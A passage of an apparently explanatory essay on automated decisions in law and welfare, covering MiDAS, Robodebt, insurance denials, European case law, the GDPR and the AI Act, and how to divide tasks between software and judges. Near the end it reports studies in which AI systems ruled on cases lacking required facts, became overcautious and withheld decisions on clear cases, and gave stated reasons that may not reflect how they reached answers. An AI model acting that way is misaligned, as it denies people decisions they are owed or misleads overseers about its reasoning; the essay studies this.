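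The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, a small fraction of those whom MiDAS had wrongly accused (Bridge Michigan, 2024). One reason fewer people were eligible, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), was a 2019 state Supreme Court ruling that people had to act within six months of first losing money.

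In the separate federal case, the judge saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS had failed to meet basic standards of fairness, but would not let five claimants sue on behalf of everyone. Although a single set of rules had produced the findings, the court would still have had to examine each person's circumstances. Some people had never received a notice, others had ignored one, and the averaging had affected only some of them.

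### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia made a similar mistake with a longer period. Suppose Jonas lives in Brisbane and earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all. He then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he receives A$550 a fortnight in unemployment benefit and correctly reports no earnings.

The tax office knows only that Jonas earned A$26,000 that year. Robodebt divided such totals by 26 and used the result, in this case A$1,000, as the person's income for every fortnight. If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 should have reduced Jonas's benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights he therefore appears to owe A$5,850, although he actually owes nothing.

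The average is correct only for someone with a steady income all year, and people who move in and out of work rarely have one. It can still be a reason to investigate, but the Australian government treated it as what people had actually earned. The federal judge in Michigan wrote of MiDAS that averaging was not "inherently problematic" for investigating an overpayment but could not by itself support a finding of fraud.

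Jonas could correct the average, but he had to find payslips or bank statements that might be several years old. If he did not reply or had lost the documents, the government used the average. Robodebt thus required Jonas to prove that he did not owe the money, whereas in Germany his objection to a payment order would have required Marta to prove that he did.

### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

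A recipient who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members had full jurisdiction. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average did not show what a person had earned in any particular fortnight and so could not establish a debt. Other rulings against the method followed.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the department was able to do this. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

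The department also did not appeal. The tribunal had two tiers, and it did not publish first-tier rulings on benefits. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases and any findings about Robodebt public. By accepting each defeat, the department kept the rulings from the public. Journalists and recipients with new debts could not easily discover that the tribunal had already rejected the same calculation for somebody else.

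Holmes was scathing about the officials responsible and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also listed the tribunal among the institutions that had failed to hinder the scheme, in a passage of the report's preface quoted by Australia's banking regulator (APRA, 2024). That is a little harsh on the members who ruled against averaging, since they could decide only the case in front of them.

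Court cases ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and a class action was also under way. According to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the government closed the scheme in 2020, repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off debts of about A$1.75 billion.

The commission recommended that the government set up a system for identifying tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and bringing them to the department's attention, and that the tribunal publish significant benefit rulings. The commission's website lists 57 recommendations. The Australian Government counted 56 and accepted all of them, at least in principle.

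### Compensation

The class action first settled in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million the next year. Their lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set aside the first settlement and approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The summary of the judgment calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

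Under the new settlement, about 125,000 people share another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reports that some recipients went without food or took their own lives.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any of the new money. The notices went out by post, email, text message or online inbox. Some people who had never answered a letter about their debt presumably did not respond to the notice either. The earlier refunds of A$746 million were better designed in this respect, because the government already knew who had paid and how much.

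### Two ways for an appeal to fail

In Michigan, most people with a good case never appealed. Some did not receive the notice, some did not understand it, and others may have thought they had no chance. A better notice would have helped, and so would a rule that failing to respond is not enough to prove fraud. The rule is more reliable because it also protects people who never receive the notice.

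Robodebt shows that a successful appeal can also fail to change anything beyond the one case. The tribunal members correctly identified the fault in the method, and applying their reasoning to everyone would have ended the scheme years earlier. But the department that lost the appeals also decided whether to change the software, and it wanted the savings.

Both failures occurred in both places. The 381,000 Australians who received refunds had all paid at least part of a debt that the government later dropped. In Michigan, judges were rejecting most of the fraud findings they saw while MiDAS kept issuing new ones. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their appeals, told FOX 17 that "this is what we were trying to tell the agency the whole time". Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

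Persuading more people to appeal would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. If half of the accused in Michigan had appealed, about 34,000 cases would have gone to judges who already had a large backlog. They might all eventually have won while the software went on accusing others for the same bad reasons.

### Denied claims in American health insurance

In American health insurance, too, people appeal few decisions and many of the appeals succeed, but the first decisions seem to be much better than Michigan's. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 insurers in Medicare Advantage, a publicly funded programme of private insurance for older and disabled people, wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold on the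 federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers changed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

The four-in-five reversal rate on appeal overstates how often Medicare Advantage refusals are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a doctor may win by sending a document that was missing the first time. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general published a check of a random sample of refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of refusals a year would be wrong, but the error rate is far below the 70% that Michigan found among cases nobody had appealed.

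These statistics do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people, so they are evidence about appeals, not automation. The evidence of automation varies by company. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. If ProPublica is right, the software effectively made these decisions and the doctors only signed them.

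Families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in 2023, claiming that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care and that 90% of the program's denials were wrong. The program's role has not been proven, and UnitedHealth says it only helps to plan care and does not decide coverage. The 90% figure is the share of appeals that patients won, so it probably overstates how often the program is wrong.

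## What European law requires of an automated first decision

European human rights law lets an agency that is not independent make the first decision in a dispute, as long as a proper court can then reconsider the whole case. This is the strongest legal argument for having software rule first and a human hear the appeal. The argument is stronger for a benefits office than for a court, because the European Court of Human Rights has refused to accept a later appeal as a remedy when a court did not look impartial at first instance. Two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, add further conditions, but neither bans the design outright.

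### Deciding first without being a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK and every EU country. It entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes over their civil rights and obligations, such as the one over Jonas's €400 bill. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), the article does not oblige countries to have appeal courts. Germany can therefore give Jonas one human judge and no appeal. It is less clear whether a country could give him a human judge only on appeal.

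The argument that European law could allow an automated first decision comes from cases about Belgian doctors disciplined by their professional association. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights held that either the disciplinary body must itself meet the requirements of Article 6, or a court that does meet them must be able to review its decision with full jurisdiction, meaning power over both the facts and the law. Two years earlier, the European Court had accepted that flexibility and efficiency can justify letting a professional body decide first. The doctors in the 1983 case still won, because the association had heard them in private and Belgium's highest court could not reconsider the facts.

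A government could likewise argue that software making the first decision need not be a tribunal, because the appeal court would be one.

### How much the appeal must reopen

The Strasbourg court has sometimes accepted much less than a fresh hearing. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector had upheld an order to demolish two buildings. The inspector was not independent, since a minister could take him off the case, and the High Court could overturn his findings of fact only if they were irrational. The Strasbourg court found the High Court's limited review sufficient because planning is a specialised field, the inspector had followed a careful procedure much like a court's, and Bryan no longer disputed the main facts.

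In *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018), a judicial council had disciplined a judge, and Portugal's Supreme Court would neither re-examine the disputed facts nor hold a public hearing. The Strasbourg court found this review inadequate. It ruled that the review must suit the subject of the dispute, and that disciplinary cases need fuller review than planning cases.

The closest precedent for a benefits office is *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006). A woman had claimed housing benefit late, and a review board that included local councillors did not believe her excuse. Whether to believe her was a simple question of fact that required no expertise. Because the High Court could not decide that question afresh, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation.

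As the European Court of Human Rights summarises these cases, a reviewing court must examine simple facts more closely than technical judgements, and may examine a decision less closely if the first procedure was fair. Whether two chairs wobble is a simple fact, and a program that had read only the documents would not have heard Jonas or Marta give evidence, so Jonas would probably need a fresh hearing. It is doubtful whether England's limited appeal would be enough, because the appeal court defers to the first ruling, and judicial review would almost certainly not be enough.

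The appeal judge must also use the power to reconsider. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), a French court had treated a minister's opinion on a treaty as decisive, and the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal may not give up part of its own task. By the same reasoning, an appeal judge who adopted the software's findings without examining them would not be exercising full jurisdiction, even if the statute allowed the judge to reconsider them.

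Jonas must also be able to appeal in practice. The time limit should not run out before he can learn of the ruling, and the authorities may not rely entirely on his opponent to notify him. Fees must not be so high that he cannot afford to continue. Michigan's notices, which many people never saw, would have been hard to defend under these rules.

### When the software is part of the court

These cases all concern decisions by bodies outside the ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), Belgium tried to extend the doctrine to ordinary courts of first instance. One of the judges who convicted De Cubber had earlier investigated the same case, ordered his detention and questioned him many times. Belgium argued this did not matter, because the court of appeal in Ghent had full jurisdiction and nobody doubted its impartiality.

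The Strasbourg court rejected the argument. It said that Article 6 primarily concerns courts of first instance, and that it would make little sense for lower courts to offer less protection because countries had created higher courts to provide more. The earlier cases involved disciplinary and administrative bodies, whereas De Cubber had appeared before "a proper court". An appeal can sometimes repair a violation, but here the fault lay in the composition of the trial court, and the appeal judges in Ghent could have repaired it only by setting aside the whole judgment for that reason.

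This is a serious obstacle to a robot judge in a small claims court. If software is not an impartial tribunal, the fault again lies in who decided the case. An appeal court could repair it by setting aside every machine ruling appealed to it, but then those rulings would have no effect.

If a government argued that a dispute over €400 needs less protection than a criminal case like *De Cubber*, the argument would probably fail unless the European Court of Human Rights changed its approach. The court does look at civil proceedings as a whole, but the reasoning in *De Cubber* about why first-instance courts matter is not limited to criminal cases.

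A government could avoid the problem by putting the software in an administrative office instead of a court. Dymitruk's "zero instance" would fit here, since it takes place before a case reaches court. The *De Cubber* judgment itself relied on the distinction between administrative bodies and courts, so the change would be more than relabelling.

### Whether a machine could be a tribunal

All of this assumes that a machine cannot itself be an independent and impartial tribunal. In his Sydney lecture, Vos said that an AI can probably never be one, but acknowledged that some people disagree. He added that even if they are right, the right to a human decision is so entrenched that only legislation could change it.

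Some of the case law supports him. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. A program might pass a test of competence, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for it. However, the case was about politicians interfering in appointments and did not raise the question of whether a judge must be human.

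People who disagree with Vos can point out that Article 6 does not contain the word "human". The Strasbourg court has also interpreted "tribunal" broadly, accepting a Greek committee for forestry disputes and the Court of Arbitration for Sport. A program has no personal ties to the parties and no prospect of promotion, but its independence would depend on who controls it. If the justice ministry commissioned the software and could change it, people suing the government would have good reason to worry.

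If Vos is right, software could still make a first decision outside the courts, because the doctrine from the Belgian cases assumes that the first body is not a tribunal. But software could not replace a court's own first instance unless the parties gave up their right to one.

### Giving up the right to a judge

People can waive part of their right to a court, as they do when they agree to arbitration. Netjes and Lodder take four conditions from the case law. The waiver must be unequivocal, it must be free of constraint, the replacement procedure must have safeguards in proportion to what the person gives up, and the waiver must not conflict with an important public interest. They thought e-Court's opt-out met these conditions, despite their reservations about treating silence as consent.

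Constraint could be a problem for Vos's proposal. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a butcher paid a settlement because the authorities would otherwise have closed his shop until the trial, and the Strasbourg court did not accept that he had freely given up his right to a trial. Waiting two years for a judge is less drastic, but Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A government would be in an awkward position if people accepted the machine mainly because the country's courts were too slow.

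According to Netjes and Lodder, nobody can waive the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. If this is correct, and Vos is right about machines, even two willing companies could not agree to a ruling by software alone. The rule seems to be less strict in voluntary arbitration. In *Beg S.p.a. v. Italy* (2021), an arbitrator had links to one of the parties, and the Strasbourg court asked whether the other party had unequivocally waived its right to an impartial arbitrator. The court found that it had not, but there would have been no reason to ask if a waiver were impossible.

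### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to pay €400 has legal effects. The article applies whether or not the software uses AI, so it also covers simple programs like those behind payment orders.

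A fully automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU has said that safeguards in national law must include these rights too. Stricter rules apply to health data and other sensitive data.

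The second exception matters most for an automated small claims ruling. It would require Parliament to pass a law that authorises such rulings and lets the loser reach a human. Consent would work only if Jonas gave it expressly, so ignoring a letter like e-Court's would not count as consent.

In the master's thesis *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, Deputat (2025) points out that the right to human intervention applies only after the decision has been made, and only on request. It is therefore similar to a right of appeal, but it is weaker than Article 6 of the Convention because the person who intervenes does not have to be a judge and can be an employee of the organisation that made the decision. It is also narrower, because it protects only natural persons. If Jonas's business were a limited company, it could not use Article 22.

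The GDPR also applies to courts, but data protection authorities cannot supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. So Jonas would probably have to take an Article 22 complaint about a court's ruling to another court.

### Scores, drafts and explanations

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign an automated result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. But banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The Court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the decision, because the bank could not explain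 the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

If judges approved nearly every AI-drafted ruling, a losing party could similarly argue that the judges drew strongly on the software and that the draft was the real decision. Lawyers could use this argument to challenge the mass approvals that Vos fears. It might fail, because a judge has the whole file and must give reasons, whereas the bank had only a score. The losing party would also need figures on how often judges depart from the drafts, which courts may not collect or publish.

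*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the software had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

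The Court of Justice linked this explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people cannot effectively challenge a decision they do not understand. For Jonas, a useful explanation might be that the program gave no weight to his photographs because they were undated, so he would know what to bring to the appeal.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so a quick signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

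The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. That includes Vos's most frequent example, assessing damages for an injury, which requires medical information. Explicit consent can satisfy the rule, which fits his plan to start with people who agree. The UK also remains bound by Article 6 of the Convention, so the change in privacy law does not settle whether a court could impose a machine's ruling on people who have not agreed.

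### The AI Act and courts

The EU's AI Act does not list AI judges among its banned uses of AI. It classes AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same applies to AI in arbitration and similar procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative tools, such as Estonia's anonymisation program, are not high-risk. Programs that only carry out rules written by people do not count as AI under the act, so it should not affect most payment order software.

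High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Vos notes that these requirements still allow a machine to advise a judge.

Recital 61 of the preamble contains the strongest statement against AI judges: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Deputat concludes that the act in effect prohibits AI from being the sole decision-maker in court. This is a reasonable account of what the legislators wanted, but recitals only help interpret a law and cannot create a ban by themselves.

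A supporter of machine rulings could also argue that the first ruling is not "final" if the loser can appeal to a human. That argument holds if Jonas appeals, but if he does nothing, the machine's ruling becomes final without a human having decided anything, which is hard to reconcile with the recital.

The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 to clarify the high-risk categories. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft says that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. A tool that drafts judgments would therefore stay in the category for courts even if a judge rewrote every draft. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that tools used by the parties' lawyers are outside this category, because lawyers do not act for the court. Outside the courts, the insurance category covers software that sets a health insurance premium but not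 software that checks whether a claim is valid, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act.

The high-risk rules for courts do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists delays in technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

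### Would it be lawful in the EU today?

Nobody can be sure what European law requires of an automated first decision, because the European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have ruled on a decision made by software. None of the 50 most recent entries in *Article 6 Civil*, the court's list of notable cases up to the end of October 2026, is about such a decision.

If Germany replaced its small claims judges with software, the scheme would probably be unlawful even if the loser could appeal and get a fresh hearing. The main reasons would be *De Cubber* and national constitutions that, like Estonia's, reserve judging for the courts. The AI Act would matter less because its rules for courts are not yet in force.

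A separate office that issued automated rulings would have a much better chance of complying with European law. A statute would have to authorise it and protect any sensitive data. Jonas would have to receive the ruling, understand the reasons for it and be able to afford a fresh hearing before a judge. If he were a consumer, a court would also have to be able to check the contract for unfair terms, even if he never replied.

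It would be safer still to let him cancel the ruling by objecting to it, as German debtors already can with a payment order. The software would then decide only undisputed claims, and a human court would make the first ruling on whether the chairs wobble.

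## Which tasks go to the machine and which stay with a judge

European law limits what a government can delegate to software but leaves many choices open. Existing and proposed schemes differ on six criteria: the sum at stake, whether anyone contests the claim, the kind of evidence, whether the law supplies a formula or an open standard, whether the parties consent, and who signs the decision.

| Scheme | Sum at stake | Contested? | Evidence | Formula or open standard | Consent | Who signs |
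|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian robot judge (never built) | Up to €7,000 | Yes | Documents | Open standard | None reported | Software |
| Vos's proposal for England | No limit set | Mainly over the amount | Not specified | Close to a formula | Both sides | Not specified |
| German payment order | No limit | No | Creditor's form | Fixed rules | Not needed, but an objection stops the order | Court, using software |
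| Dutch e-Court | Consumer debts, many under €500 | Software if not, a human if so | Documents | Fixed rules | Opt-out within a month | Software, in an arbitrator's name |
| British Columbia's tribunal | Up to C$5,000 for small claims | Yes, or default | Mostly documents | Open standard | Not needed | Tribunal member |
| Shenzhen's courts | No limit given | Yes | Documents and a hearing | Open standard | Not asked for | Judge |
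| American Arbitration Association | No limit in its rules | Yes | Documents | Open standard | Both sides | Arbitrator |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Overpayment plus up to four times as much | Sometimes | Wage records and a questionnaire | Open standard (intent), treated as a formula | None | Agency |
| Australia's Robodebt | Any alleged overpayment | Sometimes | Tax records and any payslips | Formula | None | Department |

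The amount at stake does little to explain which decisions are automated. Germany sets no maximum for automated payment orders, while in British Columbia a human decides even a C$400 dispute. The working court and arbitration schemes are more consistent about disputed claims, which go to a human. Michigan and Australia, however, let software decide disputed questions about people who had not agreed to this.

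### Testing the criteria

A limit on the sum is easy to apply, but €400 may be trivial to a landlord and a month's food to a tenant. Briggs would keep a human for anyone who could lose a home or all their money, which comes closer to what matters. Software would struggle to apply that test, because Marta's claim form doesn't record Jonas's finances. A limit per case also ignores how often the software repeats a mistake. If the software wrongly allows a €30 late fee in 100,000 cases, creditors collect €3 million they weren't owed, and no single debtor has enough at stake to justify hiring a lawyer.

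Silence is a poor sign that a debtor accepts the claim. When British Columbia's tribunal cancels a default decision, the usual reason is that the notice never arrived. It would be safer to let software rule only if the debtor has shown some knowledge of the claim, for instance by logging in or admitting part of it. In undefended cases, software can also look for reasons to refuse the claim, since the defendant is not there to give any. Karin Schwartz, a California judge writing in the Daily Journal, has explored having AI review requests for default judgments in this way while the judge remains responsible for the decision.

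Cases decided on documents alone seem to suit software, since it can read everything a judge would read, but the documents may leave out something important. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI on real criminal cases with public recordings. When they replaced the audio with a written description, their system's average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, more than twice the effect of removing any other part. They had chosen cases with recordings, so the loss might be smaller in a dispute over a bill.

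A correct formula still gives wrong results when the facts put into it are wrong. Robodebt's division was correct, but the fortnightly incomes it produced were fictitious. Software can look up what courts award for a back injury, but someone must first decide whether the accident caused the pain or the claimant already had it.

Consent means little if people choose the machine only to avoid a two-year wait for a judge. A government that relies on consent could offer the machine only where a judge is available within a few months.

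The signature is the weakest of the six criteria. e-Court's automated awards carried an arbitrator's name too.

### Rules and standards

Many scholars would give rules to the machine and leave standards to a judge. A rule's content is fixed before the case begins. Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa, in a chapter of *Justice, Trade, Security, and Individual Freedoms in the Digital Society* (2021), give an example from the Australian state of Victoria, where drivers lose their licence if their blood alcohol exceeds 0.05%, or if there is any trace of alcohol and they have held the licence for less than three years. A program needs only two numbers to apply this rule. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its precise content only when someone applies it to a particular journey.

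The line between tasks for a machine and tasks for a judge is less clear than it looks. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving, software written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while software written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Someone had to decide whether four miles an hour over the limit counts and whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or many, and if programmers make these choices, they are making law.

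Software has also become much better at applying standards. Tu and colleagues had lawyers prepare three judgments for each case: the court's own, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law does not support. They then checked which judgment's outcome was closest to that of each model's ruling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 94% of 128 test cases, and in most of the others it was too rigid. Smaller models missed more often, usually by relying on unsupported grounds.

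Sentencing leaves judges a lot of discretion, so this is evidence against the view that AI can't apply open standards. But it measures whether the models agreed with the court, not whether the sentences were just. The cases were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has found the same rigidity in his experiments. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that sympathy for a defendant slightly influenced human judges in a war crimes case but did not influence the AI. In a case about which state's law applied, the AI models followed the rules without error, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. In an earlier paper, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried and failed to prompt an older model, GPT-4o, to behave more like a human judge. Whether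 this rigidity is a fault depends on the case, and a tenant with an unsympathetic manner might prefer the AI because sympathy does not influence it.

Paar (2026) takes a firmer position, arguing that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision, and that these are differences in kind rather than degree. The results from *JusticeAxis* make the claim about legal skills hard to maintain. The claim about fact-finding is stronger where a judge has to question two people who contradict each other. On justification, Posner agrees that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, although people suspect the same of judges. In the closest cases, he would still want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

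### Routine and novel cases

Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, would divide cases by difficulty. Wu studied how Facebook and Twitter remove forbidden posts. Software handled most of them, but both companies still needed people for the hard ones, and Facebook was setting up an independent board to decide the hardest.

Wu wants courts to automate routine motions so that judges have more time for hard cases. His model is an aircraft's autopilot, which leaves emergencies to the pilot. A case can be hard because legal principles conflict, because so much is at stake that a person ought to decide, or because software misses the context, as when someone jokes about killing her husband. Wu considers it backward that American courts began automating with bail and sentencing.

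Wu argued for keeping humans partly because he thought the software of 2019 could do little more than follow rules and copy patterns. He allowed that this might change, and it has. If software can now handle many hard cases, difficulty alone does not justify reserving them for a judge, though high stakes still might.

A more lasting objection is that an important case can look routine. The car loan in *Banco Español de Crédito* looked like an ordinary default until a judge in Sabadell read the contract's terms. A program that sorted cases by their resemblance to earlier ones would probably have classed it as routine, yet the case went on to unsettle payment order procedures in several countries.

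### Dividing a case into stages

Software could instead do part of the work in every case. This avoids sorting whole cases into easy and hard, but the software can still influence more than the tasks it performs. Gascón Inchausti (2025), in *Regulating the Use of AI in Civil Proceedings*, points out that a judge makes many decisions before the judgment, such as which evidence to admit, and that anything that influences the proceedings can influence the result. For example, if software excludes Jonas's photographs because they were submitted late, that exclusion may decide the case.

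A stage can also serve purposes besides producing a result. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* criticises the common assumption that a machine can replace a judge if it reaches the same decisions for the same reasons. At a hearing, for example, a judge may notice that both sides would accept a compromise, and a program that only predicted the judgment would miss this.

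Crootof doubts that combining humans and machines will give courts the best of both. She expects some judges to trust the software too much and stop exercising their own skills, and others to ignore good advice. If each judge follows the software only some of the time, rulings could become less predictable than they were without it. Her essay opens by treating the Estonian robot judge as a real project, but her argument does not depend on it.

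She also fears "lock-in", where budgets and habit make rules hard to change once a court has turned them into code. Judges who step in only for exceptional cases may not notice that the ordinary result has become unfair, because an unfair result no longer looks like an exception.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman offer a good reply to the first worry in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. How judges use a model's output depends on how the software presents it, so designers can make uncritical reliance less likely. The worry about lock-in is harder to answer. A court can in principle correct a program everywhere at once, which is faster than persuading thousands of judges, but whoever controls the program may not want to correct it, as happened with Robodebt.

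### Who should sort the cases

Wu calls the border between human and machine decisions the "linchpin" of a mixed system and asks who decides when a human should decide. If a program marks a case as easy, no judge will read it unless a party appeals. The program is already exercising judicial power when it does this, because it decides that the arguments in the case do not need a judge.

AI systems can be bad at recognising when they should not decide. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading AI platforms on cases written from Colorado's training materials for officials who assess unemployment claims. Some cases lacked a fact the law requires. The platforms were given the relevant law, but they averaged only 15% accuracy on the incomplete cases because they usually ruled anyway. More elaborate prompts made them too cautious, so they also held back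 on clear cases.

The researchers got much better results when they made the model list every legal requirement and look for a fact supporting each one before ruling. If any requirement lacked support, the model had to name it and leave the case undecided. This method was right in 89% of all cases. It might have stopped many of MiDAS's fraud findings, which lacked evidence of intent.

A sorting program also has trouble learning from its mistakes. In the general problem, which researchers call "learning to defer", a system must either answer a question or pass it to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a version in which the experts have a queue and the system learns the right answer only for the questions it passes on. A court would face the same difficulty, because if the program wrongly keeps a case and nobody appeals, no judge makes the ruling that would reveal the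 error. If the program passes on too many cases, people wait longer for a judge.

Wu suggests copying certiorari, the procedure by which the US Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear, and leaves open whether people or software would choose. But a judge has already decided the cases of people who seek certiorari. At first instance it would be safer to let the program send cases to a judge but never keep a case from a judge against a party's wishes. Parliament or a public rules committee would set the criteria, and either party could demand a human judge without giving reasons, as with a German objection. Judges would also decide a random sample of the cases the program had kept, so that the court could find the program's errors.

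### A deposit dispute in six tasks

Suppose Jonas moves out of a flat he rented from Marta, and she keeps €800 of his deposit to repaint the living room. The wall has scuffs and a burn mark. Jonas says the scuffs are normal and that the burn was there when he moved in. A court could divide the work as follows.

1. **Checking Jonas's claim and delivering it: software.** The rules are fixed. If nothing shows that Marta received the claim, a court official follows up, so that a failed delivery does not pass for silence.
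2. **Summarising both sides: software.** A language model can do this quickly. As in the American Arbitration Association's procedure, Marta and Jonas each correct the summary of their own case, and the judge also gets the original documents.
3. **Finding gaps in the evidence: software.** It works through a checklist and asks for whatever is missing, such as the inventory from the day Jonas moved in. An unnecessary request costs a few days, so mistakes here are cheap.
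4. **Deciding who made the burn mark: a judge.** The inventory does not mention the wall, and Marta and Jonas contradict each other. Someone has to question them both.
5. **Deciding whether the scuffs are fair wear and tear: a judge, with software as a check.** This is an open standard, and Marta and Jonas should be able to argue with the person who applies it. After forming a view, the judge could see how a model would decide.
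6. **Calculating the deduction: software.** Suppose the law treats paint as lasting ten years and the paint was eight years old. If Jonas is responsible for the damage, he owes a fifth of the €800, or €160. The judge confirms the paint's age, because if it was only two years old he would owe €640.

The fifth task is the hardest to assign. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that language models, used properly, can approximate judgments about what is reasonable reliably enough to justify careful adoption in legal practice. Deposit disputes are common and involve similar scuffs, so a model might treat tenants more consistently than a hundred different judges would. A court could let the model decide this question first if either side could still take the question to a judge.

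This division saves less than full automation, because the judge still has to hold a hearing about the burn mark. But if Jonas admits making the mark and disputes only the scuffs, the judge may be able to decide from the photographs. If the parties also agree about the scuffs, software can do the remaining calculation without a judge.

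## Whether automated rulings fall mainly on poorer litigants

If software decides €800 deposit disputes while judges decide million-euro contract disputes, software will decide most of the cases that poorer people bring or defend. Richer people will have a judge for their large disputes, and may be able to pay for one in their small disputes too.

Suppose a court gives all claims under €1,000 to software but lets either side pay €150 to have a judge decide instead. A phone company could treat the fee as a business expense and pay it whenever it expected the software to rule against it. A customer who had just lost his job could not afford to. The rule would also apply to a millionaire disputing a €60 parking charge, but he could pay the charge without hardship.

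### Accuracy, dignity and attention

One worry is that the software may make more errors than a judge, or may be accurate on average but wrong more often about poorer people. In Michigan and Australia, averaging earnings over time harmed people with irregular earnings but not those on a steady salary. Testers can detect this problem if they compare error rates by income.

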